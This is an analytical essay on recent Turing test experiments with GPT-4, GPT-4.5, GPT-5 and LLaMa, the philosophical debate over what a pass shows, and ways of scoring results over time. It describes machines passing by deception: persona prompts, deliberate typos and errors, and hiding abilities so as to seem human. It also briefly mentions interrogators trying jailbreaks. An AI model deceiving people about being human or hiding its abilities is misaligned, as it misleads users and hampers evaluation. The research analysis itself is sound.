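The students were better interrogators than the online participants against every machine. LLaMa with the persona beat the real humans when online participants judged, but lost slightly more often than it won when students did. The students could ask about lunch spots on campus or the latest slang, and they asked more questions about logic and maths. The online participants asked more about emotions and tried more often to get witnesses to say something taboo. But the choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, because students did better with all but one of the question types Jones and Bergen distinguished.

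When games were lengthened from five minutes to fifteen, LLaMa's win rate against online participants fell from 65% to 55.6%, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Both falls could be due to chance, though they are in the direction one would expect if interrogators make good use of extra time. LLaMa's overall win rate barely changed, from 56% to 55.6%, but the short games included other participants and the long games did not. Fifteen minutes was not enough for interrogators to expose GPT-5, which won 59.3% of its games.

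### What the interrogators asked

Turing imagined questions about poetry, arithmetic and chess. Jones and Bergen's interrogators most often made small talk (61% of games), for example by asking what the witness did for a living. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half the games, asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested the witness's awareness of its surroundings, such as the weather, in 13%. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning.

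Interrogators were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences, perhaps because models are trained on so much text about being in love or feeling the wind. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions. Few people tried either, and those who did may simply have been better interrogators.

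Interrogators most often cited the witness's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%) as reasons for their verdicts. Their verdicts were more reliable when they cited how directly a witness dealt with questions, or judged a witness human because it didn't know something an AI should know. More confident interrogators were more often right about ELIZA but more often wrong about GPT-4.5 with the persona, the strongest machine.

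### The opposite result in New Zealand

Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's description as closely as possible. They recruited people at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, put the interrogator and the witnesses in separate rooms, and let everybody practise with a dummy chatbot first. Each person played only once, in one role. They ran 37 games with a machine, GPT-4-Turbo, and 37 in which a man pretended to be a woman. The second set supplied the baseline that Turing's criterion requires.

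In the man-woman games, 16 of the 37 interrogators (43%) correctly identified the man. Against GPT-4-Turbo, 36 of 37 (97%) were right. The man misled 57% of interrogators and GPT-4-Turbo only 3%, so GPT-4-Turbo failed by Turing's criterion. With only 37 man-woman games, the true baseline for correct answers could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 59%, but GPT-4-Turbo would have failed against any baseline in that range.

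Temtsin and colleagues conclude that it is premature to claim that a model has passed the Turing test, and suggest that their result may hold for other language models too. Their experiment can't show that it does, because they tested only one model with one prompt.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different machines. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and its closest match in Jones and Bergen's study is GPT-4o without a persona. The students in that study identified GPT-4o in 45 of 54 games (83%), even though they had only five minutes. With samples of 54 and 37 games, chance could account for much of the remaining gap between 83% and 97%.

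The prompt probably matters at least as much as the model. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to play a student at their university with a unisex name. But they also told it to answer in up to two sentences of "formal language" while making frequent grammatical errors and leaving out punctuation, which is an odd way for a student to chat. It was to answer questions strictly and seldom ask one back. They also asked it to wait before replying, which a language model can't do unless the software around it adds a delay. Jones and Bergen's persona was almost the opposite, with slang and very short replies, and GPT-4.5 scored 37 percentage points higher with it than without it.

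The remaining factor is the protocol, which gave the Christchurch interrogators practice, a quiet room, unlimited time and a human witness whose task was to help them. All of these should make a machine easier to catch. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant link between the length of a game and the accuracy of the verdict, but this is weak evidence that time doesn't matter, because only one interrogator misidentified the machine and there were almost no errors for extra time to prevent. Interrogators also chose when to stop, and those who found the task hard may have gone on longer.

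The obvious way to settle the matter would be to test a strong model with a good persona prompt under the Christchurch protocol, but nobody has done this yet. It is too late to try it with GPT-4.5, but anyone can still download LLaMa-3.1, so a researcher could test that model with Jones and Bergen's prompt.

### A test in Finnish

A test from Finland supplies some of the missing evidence by combining a newer model with no time limit. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected the machine to fail because models learn from much less Finnish text than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from formal written Finnish.

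Each of the 36 participants played two games at once, as the interrogator in one and a witness in the other. The interrogator typed a question, saw an answer from a human and one from GPT-5.2 side by side, and made a provisional choice. The interrogator gave a final verdict after at least three questions, and typically about five. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own prompt so that their skill at prompting wouldn't affect the result. The prompt described a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who writes casually, forgets details and avoids lists and constant friendly agreement. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. They admit that this may have helped the model by removing a clue that might have given it away.

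Seventeen of the 36 final verdicts (47%) were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count as either. Interrogators did worst when they judged by language. They took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 cases, and were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. They did better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, or for known weaknesses of language models.

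The Finnish result makes it hard to attribute the machine's success to haste. It also suggests how much GPT-4-Turbo may have lost by writing formally in Christchurch, if interrogators there also took casual language as a sign of a human. But the Finnish test had an unusual format, in which the interrogator compared pairs of answers to a handful of questions. This gave the machine fewer chances to slip up than an hour of free conversation would.

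### What counts as a pass

Researchers have used at least three pass marks, and the same machine can pass one and fail another. If a machine has to win 30% of its games, a figure from Turing's forecast, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa pass even without a persona. Jones and Bergen instead count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. Turing's own criterion compares the machine's win rate with how often interrogators are wrong about the man in a man-woman game, which Jones and Bergen did not run. If their interrogators had been wrong about the man 57% of the time, as in Christchurch, GPT-4.5 with the persona would have passed comfortably and LLaMa, with 56%, would have just missed.

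Temtsin and colleagues prefer the man-woman baseline because it is closest to Turing's intention. They accept that it takes a lot of effort to run and that their own baseline did not differ significantly from 50%, so some researchers may reasonably use 50% instead.

### Passing by failing to find a difference

With the 50% mark, a small or careless study helps the machine, because the machine passes if researchers *fail* to find a difference, and a study like that is likely to miss one. In most experiments, researchers hope to find a difference, so such a study would count against them.

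Suppose a tester runs only ten games and passes any machine whose win rate is not significantly below 50%. By the usual convention, a result is significantly below 50% if random guessing by the judges would produce one that low less than 5% of the time. Ten tosses of a fair coin give two heads or fewer about 5.5% of the time, so a machine that wins two of its ten games passes. ELIZA, whose true win rate is about 23%, would pass about 70% of such tests.

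Jones and Bergen's larger samples reduce this problem but don't remove it. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of 76 games against online participants, or 42%, which was not significantly below 50% but would have been over 300 games. LLaMa with the persona won 49 of 108 games against students, so its true win rate could plausibly be anything from 36% to 55%. LLaMa still passed, even though Jones and Bergen halved the probabilities in these tests to make it harder for a machine to pass.

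Inattentive interrogators cause the same problem as a small sample. If they all clicked at random to collect the payment, every machine would win about half its games and pass. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. It won 31 of 133 five-minute games, and if every interrogator had clicked at random, the chance of it winning so few would have been far less than one in a million. So at least some interrogators must have been paying attention, and the test could detect a difference between a human and a weak machine.

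Rahimov and colleagues think a good test would expose such a simple program more often. Jones and Bergen reply that many interrogators chose ELIZA because it was unlike the modern, helpful chatbot they had in mind, not simply because they were gullible. One interrogator wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

Comparison with ELIZA can show only that a test detects large differences; interrogators who pass that check may still miss smaller ones. Segersven and Henttonen had no weak machine for comparison, and their 36 verdicts are compatible with a true accuracy of about two-thirds. Their participants' consistent mistakes about colloquial Finnish are some evidence that they were trying, since random clicking would not produce such a pattern.

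In a stricter test, the researchers would decide in advance how close to 50% is close enough, say between 45% and 55%, and the machine would pass only if the data ruled out everything outside that range. With 400 games the margin of error is about five points either way, so such a test would need well over 400 games per machine. Jones and Bergen ran 254 five-minute games with GPT-4.5 and the persona, more than with any other machine.

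Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, so here the researchers did find a difference between the machine and real people. Reversing every verdict would have made the interrogators right 73% of the time. By a strict standard of indistinguishability, GPT-4.5 failed because interrogators picked it over real people too often. Rahimov and colleagues go further and argue that a machine should never beat real people at this game, so a score above 50% shows that something was wrong with the experiment. But if two humans competed as witnesses, interrogators might well pick one of them more often, and Jones and Bergen suggest that their human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

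Even a very large test with attentive interrogators can't show that there is no difference to find. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of short written answers to questions about stories, one by a human and one by a GPT model. When asked to pick the human's answer, people had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.10 against GPT-4 but only 0.27 against GPT-5, where zero is chance. Yet a simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors distinguished GPT-5's answers from human ones with about 92% accuracy, and GPT-5 itself had a d′ of 2.01 as the judge. The study used single answers, not conversations, but it shows that people can be close to chance while the texts still differ in ways a better judge could use.

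## Judging what a pass shows: intelligence or humanlikeness

If a machine passed a large, carefully run Turing test, Turing would have said that it could think. Some critics reply that a pass would show only that the machine resembles a person, and others that a machine could pass with no intelligence at all. Forecasters need to know who is right, because a trend in test scores can predict progress only in what the scores measure.

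### The case for the test

An interrogator can ask about anything people can put into words, so a machine can't prepare for just one subject, as a chess program does. She can also follow up on a weak answer. In another of Turing's imagined conversations, the witness has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The witness says it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests a winter's day, which does scan, and the witness points out that nobody wants to be compared to one. Someone who had only memorised facts about sonnets would struggle to answer these follow-up questions.

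Jones and Bergen think the Turing test has an advantage over ordinary benchmarks because it has no answer key and the interrogator is looking for faults. A high score on a fixed set of questions may mean only that a model has memorised the answers or found a shortcut.

Turing also argued that nobody can observe another person's thoughts. We credit other people with minds because of how they talk and behave, and Turing thought we should extend this "polite convention" to a machine that talks equally well. One objection is that we also know other people have brains like ours and grew up much as we did, so when they talk sensibly, we can reasonably assume that the causes are similar to those of our own talk. A machine's conversation may have quite different causes.

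*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) uses two comparisons to explain why people disagree about what a pass shows. A boy can fake a cold to get out of school, because a cold has a hidden cause, a germ, as well as symptoms. But nobody can fake fluency in Italian through an hour of perfect conversation, because fluency means being able to talk like that. Opponents of the test think intelligence is like the cold, and defenders think it is like fluency in Italian.

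Shieber (2004) compares the Turing test to checking whether something is a metre long by holding it against an object that we take to be a metre long. Everyone knows which property to compare when measuring length, but an interrogator can compare two witnesses in every way that text allows, including spelling and sense of humour, and many of the differences have little to do with intelligence.

### A machine that looks up its replies

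In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes an imaginary machine that would fake intelligence. Two people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Block supposes that programmers list every conversation in which the second speaker's replies make sense, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. After the interrogator's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

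This machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence belongs to its programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, which no conversation can settle.

Block also describes a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with White in one game and Black in the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. He always takes one point out of two, so his Elo rating would settle at about the average of theirs, although he may know nothing about chess strategy. Elo's formula would predict his results quite well as long as he could keep copying moves, but it would be useless once he had to play one opponent alone.

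Block's machine would be far too big to build. He uses an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's test. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the size doesn't affect his argument, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

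Shieber accepts this but argues that we don't need certainty. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which a questioner sets random challenges until the chance that the other party is bluffing is negligible. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly to only half of all possible lines of questioning. The chance that it replies sensibly in at least 75 of 100 randomly chosen tests is less than about 1 in 500, and for at least 750 of 1,000 it is less than 1 in 10²⁷. A machine that does this well can therefore almost certainly handle most of the questions it wasn't asked.

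To do that from memory, it would need an impossible amount of storage. The preceding letters make the next one fairly predictable, so English text carries about one bit of information per character, and the number of likely conversations roughly doubles with each character. Shieber estimates that the universe could store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits. The number of likely conversations exceeds that after about 670 characters, which take less than a minute to say aloud. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a table could store conversations of only about 4,000 characters, or four minutes of talk.

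The same calculation applies to a real machine. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that Jones and Bergen tested, consists of 405 billion numbers, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. A lookup table of that size could only cover conversations of up to about 43 characters, or one short message. LLaMa did well in fifteen-minute conversations, so it can't have been looking up whole conversations.

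A weak point in Shieber's argument is that real interrogators don't choose their questions at random. Most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk, and a machine needs far fewer stored replies to answer questions about jobs and hobbies than to answer every possible question. Shieber warns that a conversation proves nothing if the questioner keeps to subjects that the machine is known to handle well. Block suggests that a modest number of stored conversations and some tricks like those of the chatbot ELIZA might be enough to match ordinary people, who get bored and misread questions. So Shieber's argument works best for long tests with inventive interrogators. He claims only to have answered Block, and allows that some other argument against the test might succeed.

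### Questions about a human life

An intelligent machine might also fail the test. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) agrees with Turing that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but thinks only something that had lived a human life could pass.

French imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on what flying is, so they decide to say a machine can fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar. This rightly excludes soap bubbles and bullets, but it also excludes helicopters, jets, bats, hummingbirds and perhaps even seagulls from elsewhere. The philosophers have a test for flying like a local seagull, and French thinks Turing similarly devised a test for thinking like a human.

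He proposes to catch machines with what he calls subcognitive questions, which draw on associations that people form without noticing. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". Other questions ask people to rate, from 0 to 10, how good "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear or as the surname of a glamorous film star. Another asks how good dry leaves are as a hiding place. No dictionary mentions hiding in its definition of leaves, but anyone who has jumped into a pile of them might give a 4. The interrogator would put 50 to 100 such questions to ordinary people the day before the test, and then identify as human the witness whose answers were closer to their average.

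Even the shape of the body would affect the answers. A person with eyes on her knees would have unusual associations with long trousers and crowded corridors. Enough questions would reveal this, although nobody thinks the position of the eyes matters to intelligence. French (2000) repeats in *Peeking behind the screen* that no computer without human experience could pass a "rigorously administered" test.

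In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) agreed with French that the test is too strong, since a truly alien intelligence would fail it, but doubted that a machine needs a body to answer subcognitive questions. He got humanlike answers from a search engine by counting how often words appeared near each other on about 350 million web pages, and fixed the method in advance so he couldn't adjust it to get the answers he wanted. "Flugly" scored 1 for a Hollywood actress, 2 for an accountant in a comedy film and 10 for a teddy bear, the order French expected.

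The details make the experiment less impressive. The search engine couldn't look for words that sound like "Flugly", so Turney searched for any word beginning with "Flu", which probably matched many bears called Fluffy. Only one match against four separated the actress and the accountant. Still, French had attributed the name's appeal to its resemblance to words like "fluffy", so the search may have produced the right association in roughly the right way.

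Language models have since learned from far more text. Jones and Bergen's interrogators did particularly badly when they asked about human experiences, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary questions about life will expose a machine that hasn't lived as a human. But none of them polled people in advance and compared answers with the averages, as French's interrogator would. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, simple statistics still distinguished GPT-5's short answers from human ones, so a rigorous interrogator might well catch today's models. French's argument may therefore hold for the strictest possible test but not for the tests people actually run.

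### Imitation as a goal

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford object that the test leads researchers to work on the wrong things. To win, a machine has to persuade the interrogator that the person beside it is the machine, so its designers must make it an expert in giving a good impression. Hayes and Ford call such a machine an "artificial con artist". The winner of the Loebner competition, a chatbot contest based on Turing's game, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then went back to correct it at human typing speed.

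Hayes and Ford also compare AI to flight. Early inventors gave their machines beaks and flapping wings because birds were the only example they had. The Wright brothers instead treated lift, stability and control as separate problems and solved them with whatever worked, including box kites and catapults. Aeroplanes can now fly at three times the speed of sound but can't land on a branch, and Hayes and Ford don't count that as a failure of aviation.

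This is a strong argument against making imitation the goal of AI research, and few researchers today would disagree. It is a weaker argument against using the test as a measure, since a doctor can learn something from a patient's temperature without making it a goal to change it. Hayes and Ford's criticisms of the experiment itself matter more here, including that the result depends on how clever the interrogator is.

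The man-woman game shows why this can't easily be fixed. Hayes and Ford cite research that American women use more colour words than men, and call something crimson or scarlet where a man would say red. An interrogator who knows this can use it, so a man who wants to win must learn it too. Then someone may discover another difference. An experimenter can never say that the interrogator has tried everything, and a machine that passes this year may fail next year on a question nobody had thought of.

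### When a machine has to hide its ability

A machine that solved Turing's addition problem instantly and correctly would reveal that it was a machine, so to pass it has to answer slowly or wrongly. In *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues give the similar example of a program that has to slow down when it multiplies two five-digit numbers.

Suppose people get such sums right 70% of the time. A machine that improves from 20% to 70% becomes harder to distinguish from a person. If it then improves to 100%, it becomes easier to distinguish, unless it makes mistakes on purpose to keep its answers looking the same as before. The interrogator therefore sees progress in the first stage, but either a decline or no change in the second.

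Language models can supply more facts than any person, and ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a human in Jones and Bergen's tests. To pass, a model has to appear ignorant of most of those facts.

Hiding an ability convincingly also takes skill, because a machine posing as a 19-year-old must know which facts she would have heard of and which mistakes she would make. Capable models did this much better with Jones and Bergen's persona prompt than without it, so part of the skill in those games came from the people who wrote the prompt.

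Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that the difficulty of imitating something is not proportional to its intelligence. A program that prints a long arbitrary list of digits has no intelligence, but nobody could imitate it without the list. If dogs replaced the human witnesses and judges in the Turing test, the best human mathematician would presumably do badly.

### Fitting the interrogator's idea of a human

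Jones and Bergen suggest that the Turing test is best understood as a test of humanlikeness. In 1950, intelligence was the main thing machines lacked, so it made sense to expect questions about chess and poetry. Machines have since become good at such things, so people now look for personality and feeling instead, and a machine needs more than intelligence to seem human.

Strictly speaking, the test doesn't measure humanlikeness either. The interrogator can only compare the witnesses with her own ideas of how a person and an AI would talk, and she picks the witness that fits the first better or the second worse. This explains how GPT-4.5 could beat real people at seeming human, which would otherwise sound impossible, and why ELIZA's rudeness won it some games.

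People can fail for the same reason. Hayes and Ford report that some judges at the Loebner competition took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative and well-constructed paragraphs. Block worried in 1981 that judges might reject an intelligent machine because of its style, or accept a mindless one because they were gullible. He thought it silly to make the nature of intelligence depend on such judgments.

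Jones and Bergen deny that models pass by superficial tricks alone, such as slang and missing punctuation. They argue that in a three-party test a machine has to seem more human than at least half of the people it is paired with, which such tricks can't achieve. I find this only partly convincing. If interrogators overrate slang, a machine that uses it can beat people who don't, as seems to have happened in the Finnish test. But slang wouldn't help a machine that couldn't follow the conversation, so a model needs considerable ability with language to win, and may also need the tricks.

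### Credit for partial progress

Hayes and Ford complain that the test detects only complete success. They say that a man pretending to be a woman would almost always lose if 10% of his remarks seemed unfeminine. A rough calculation supports this. If each remark has a 10% chance of giving him away, he gets through twenty remarks undetected only 12% of the time. With a 20% chance per remark, that falls to about 1%. With a 5% chance it rises to about 36%, and with a 1% chance to about 82%. Halving his error rate from 20% to 10% is a big improvement, but it would be hard to notice in a few dozen games.

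Jones and Bergen's win rates differed widely between machines, which shows that this criticism goes too far. French makes the related objection that a good test of intelligence should at least roughly reflect known differences in intelligence. Sparrows are more intelligent than spiders, dogs more than sparrows, and adults more than eight-year-olds, but all the animals fail the Turing test.

In *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, Cohen (2005) asks which features of a challenge problem help AI researchers make progress, and credits Turing's test with some of them. He finds it paradoxical that some critics want an even broader test, such as one that covers the physical world as well as language. A broader test might be better evidence of intelligence, but if it were also all-or-nothing, researchers would have to wait even longer for any sign of progress.

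The computer scientist Mark Riedl designed an alternative that gives partial credit. MIT Technology Review describes his Lovelace 2.0 test, in which a judge asks a machine to create something, such as a drawing of a poodle climbing the Empire State Building. If the machine succeeds, the judge adds harder criteria until it fails, and the score is the number of rounds. This makes gradual improvement visible, but the judge decides how much harder each round is, so the step from three rounds to four may be much bigger than the step from two to three.

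Another approach is to use several tests. About 50 researchers met in Austin, Texas, in January 2015 to discuss a replacement for the Turing test, and according to Scientific American they came to favour a competition with several events, much as athletic ability is judged across more than one event. A machine could then improve at one event but not another. To plot overall progress as a single line, however, someone would have to decide how many points each event is worth.

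Hernández-Orallo and colleagues consider removing humans from the test and having programs compete with each other. They use matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. They describe three very simple programs that play both roles. The second beats the first and ties with the third, but the first beats the third, so no single number per program could represent all three results.

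They propose averaging each program's results over many opponents. They would start with a large population of mostly simple programs, give more weight to those that do well, and repeat this so that the opponents gradually become more intelligent. They admit that the full calculation seems impossible in practice and suggest approximating it with ratings like Elo's. Their method would remove the human reference point, but also the connection with human conversation that made Turing's game interesting.

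### From a single pass to a trend

Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not in the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. His argument is therefore about what a single pass proves, and we can't use it to judge whether machines with rising scores are becoming more capable. Shieber's calculation is more helpful for that question. A machine that relied on stored conversations could handle only about one more character of conversation each time its memory doubled, so a thousandfold increase would add only about ten. So if machines quickly get better at long, varied conversations, bigger tables of replies can't be the reason.

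French's seagull example suggests how a trend in test scores could miss real progress. Someone who had plotted aeroplanes' results in the seagull test from the Wright brothers to the jet age would have seen almost no improvement, and might have concluded that aviation had stopped advancing. Turing test scores could likewise stay flat while machines became better at science or programming without becoming any more like people, so a flat trend is poor evidence that AI has stopped advancing.

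A rising win rate can mislead too. *The flawed Turing test* applies Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a measure to make decisions, the more they will distort it. Developers who know that investors or journalists are watching the test can work on typing errors and personas instead of anything more useful. If a forecaster plotted GPT-4.5's win rate without the persona one year and with it the next, the chart would show a large improvement even though the model had not changed.

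If Jones and Bergen are right about what the test measures, a trend in its scores can still help predict how well machines will pass for people. Such predictions matter to anyone worried about fraud, or about companies quietly replacing customer-service chat staff with machines. Five-minute games may be a poor guide to a confidence trick that takes weeks, so Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or several hours, which would better show whether a machine can keep up the deception.

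## Turning verdicts into a score and repeating it over the years

To forecast how well machines will pass for people, a researcher first has to turn interrogators' verdicts into numbers that can go on a graph. Elo's formula does this if we run it backwards. When a machine wins a share *p* of its games against human witnesses, its rating relative to theirs is

400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p))

The human witnesses as a group have a rating of zero, and so does a machine that wins half its games.

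### Ratings from win rates

Applying the formula to Jones and Bergen's results gives these ratings. GPT-5 played fifteen-minute games and the other machines played five-minute ones.

| Machine | Games won | Rating | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 185 of 254 | +171 | +123 to +219 |
| GPT-5 with persona | 89 of 150 | +66 | +9 to +122 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 139 of 247 | +44 | 0 to +88 |
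| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 47 of 123 | −84 | −147 to −20 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 50 of 141 | −104 | −164 to −44 |
| ELIZA | 31 of 133 | −207 | −277 to −137 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 27 of 125 | −224 | −298 to −150 |

These ratings use the exact counts, so they differ slightly from what the rounded win rates would give (73%, for example, converts to +173). The last column shows how far luck could have moved each rating. With 254 games, the rating for GPT-4.5 with the persona has a margin of error of about 48 points either way, and halving that would take four times as many games. If the best machine gained 50 points a year, as chess programs did for decades, two tests of this size held a year apart could easily miss the gain, because the difference between two such ratings has a margin of error of about 68 points.

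GPT-4.5's rating is 275 points higher with the persona prompt than without it. Without the prompt, it is only about 100 points above ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Adding the prompt therefore raised the rating more than twice as much as replacing ELIZA with one of the strongest models of early 2025.

ELIZA and GPT-4o are tied, since the 17-point gap between them is far smaller than the margin of error. But any scale of general ability would put them far apart, because GPT-4o can write a computer program or explain a contract, while ELIZA mostly turns the user's sentences into questions.

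A machine's rating also depends on who takes part. LLaMa with the persona has a rating of +106 from the online participants' games and −32 from the students' games. The students may have been better judges, but they also served as the human witnesses in their games and may have been more convincing in that role. Zero on this scale is the average rating of the people a researcher recruits, so if next year's recruits are more convincing, every machine's rating will fall.

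Jones and Bergen's machines played only against people, so nobody can check whether these ratings also predict results between two machines, as chess ratings do.

### When judges prefer one answer

A two-party test has no second witness for the machine to beat, and so no win rate. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), gives such tests a score that corrects for a judge's general willingness to answer "human". It uses two percentages: how often a judge calls humans human, and how often she calls machines human. We convert each percentage into a z-score, a position on the bell curve, which is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Then we subtract:

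d′ = z(humans judged human) − z(machines judged human)

d′ is 0 if a judge gives the verdict "human" to machines as often as to humans, whether that is 20% or 90% of the time. It rises as she gets better at telling them apart, and it is negative if she gives that verdict to machines more often than to humans.

The correction can change a study's conclusion. *Judging the Judges*, by Rathi, Bergen and Jones, compared three kinds of judge on the same 616 two-party conversations. The witness was a machine, usually GPT-4o, in 395 of them and a student in the rest. The judges were the students who had asked the questions, fifty other people who each read 50 transcripts, and GPT-4o, which also judged the transcripts.

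| Judge | Accuracy | Humans judged human | Machines judged human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live interrogators | 64% | 71% | 40% | 0.81 |
| Transcript readers | 60% | 73% | 47% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 92% | 75% | 0.73 |

Rathi and colleagues conclude from the accuracy figures that GPT-4o was a significantly worse judge than people. But GPT-4o answered "human" 81% of the time, although nearly two-thirds of the witnesses were machines, and this habit explains most of its errors. Its d′, calculated from their percentages, is about the same as the human readers'. The formula assumes that judges' impressions of humans and of machines follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be quite true. Still, GPT-4o seems to have been about as sensitive as people to the differences between humans and machines, but too ready to answer "human".

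### GPT-4 and GPT-5 in the same experiment

Zhao and colleagues used d′ to compare two generations of models. Each of their 3,824 human judges saw one pair of answers to a question about a short story. Some had to pick the human's answer and others the model's. All the answers were correct, so nobody could spot the model by a misunderstanding of the story. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also judged their own generation's answers.

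| Judges and texts | Pick the model's answer | Pick the human's answer |
|---|---|---|
| People judging GPT-4 | 1.36 (75%) | 1.10 (71%) |
| People judging GPT-5 | 0.77 (65%) | 0.27 (55%) |
| GPT-4 judging GPT-4 | 0.79 (65%) | −1.11 (29%) |
| GPT-5 judging GPT-5 | 2.09 (85%) | 2.01 (84%) |

The percentages show how often a judge with that d′ would be right if she had no preference for the first or the second answer.

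People found GPT-5 much harder to spot than GPT-4. Nobody told either model to imitate a person, so a cleverer persona can't explain the difference. That makes this result better evidence of a change in the models than Jones and Bergen's win rates. But the judges held no conversation, so the experiment leaves out most of what makes the Turing test hard.

The two columns are also surprisingly far apart. When a human wrote one of two answers and a model wrote the other, picking the human's answer is logically the same task as picking the model's. Yet people judging GPT-5 had a d′ of 0.77 with one instruction and 0.27 with the other. GPT-5 came out about 29 months after GPT-4. If d′ kept falling in a straight line, people asked to pick the human's answer would be reduced to guessing by spring 2026, and people asked to pick the model's answer by autumn 2028. Any two points fit a straight line,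 so there is no evidence that d′ falls linearly under either instruction.

Part of the fall in d′ comes from judges continuing to rely on the length of answers. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges successfully used length to tell them apart. GPT-5's answers were not noticeably longer. They had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors than people's, but judges made little use of those clues.

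The simple statistical classifier distinguished GPT-4's answers from human ones 98.3% of the time, and GPT-5's 92.5% of the time. On the same scale as the judges, its d′ fell from about 4.2 to 2.9, so GPT-5's answers really were more like people's than GPT-4's were.

### The Loebner Prize

Two models are too few to show a trend. The longest series of Turing tests is the Loebner Prize, an annual contest that ran from 1991 to 2019. The businessman Hugh Loebner paid for it. Biever (2023) reports in *The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail* that it ended because Loebner had died and the money had run out.

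It is hard to draw a trend from nearly three decades of annual results because the organisers kept changing the rules. In the first few contests, judges had to keep to one topic with each program. From 1995 they could ask about anything, which made the test much harder, so a program could have improved and still scored worse. Conversations later lasted from about five minutes to more than twenty. In 2019 members of the public voted for the programs they liked best, and there were no human witnesses for comparison.

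The annual prize also went to the most humanlike program of the year, however weak the field. The chatbot Mitsuku won every year from 2016 to 2019, which shows that it was more humanlike than the other entrants, but not whether it was getting closer to passing for a person.

### Putting the published results in order

A forecaster could instead try to build a series from separate studies. The earliest results for large language models come from two-party tests. *Who are you?* reports that interrogators in one of these tests judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, and judged humans to be human in 66%. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) report rates of 54% for GPT-4, 67% for humans and 22% for ELIZA. When they repeated the test with students, GPT-4o with the same prompt scored 77% and humans scored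 71%.

We can roughly convert these figures into three-party win rates. Suppose a judge forms a separate opinion of each witness, as in a two-party test, and tosses a coin if both seem human or both seem like machines. The machine's win rate is then 50% plus half the difference between the machine's percentage and the human's. For GPT-4o, this gives 50% + (77% − 71%)/2 = 53%. For ELIZA, it gives 27.5%, close to the 27% that ELIZA scored with online participants in three-party games. The conversion may slightly overstate the machines' win rates, since a judge who can compare two witnesses directly should do better than one who tosses a coin.

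Here are the main results in the order in which companies released the models, including the tests in New Zealand and Finland:

| Model and year of release | Test | Win rate or equivalent | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023), best prompt | two-party, public website | 42% | −57 |
| GPT-4 (2023), with persona | two-party, 5 minutes | 43.5% | −45 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2023), student prompt | three-party, no time limit, New Zealand | 2.7% | −623 |
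| GPT-4o (2024), with persona | two-party, students | 53% | +21 |
| GPT-4o (2024), no persona | three-party, 5 minutes | 21.6% | −224 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025), with persona | three-party, 5 minutes | 73% | +171 |
| GPT-5 (2025), with persona | three-party, 15 minutes | 59.3% | +66 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025), own prompt | pairs of answers, Finnish | 48.5% | −11 |

The personas of GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 score −45, +21 and +171, which looks like rapid and accelerating progress. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the scores go from +171 to +66 and then −11, which looks like a steady decline. Both series consist of real results in the right order, but they differ mostly because the test changed.

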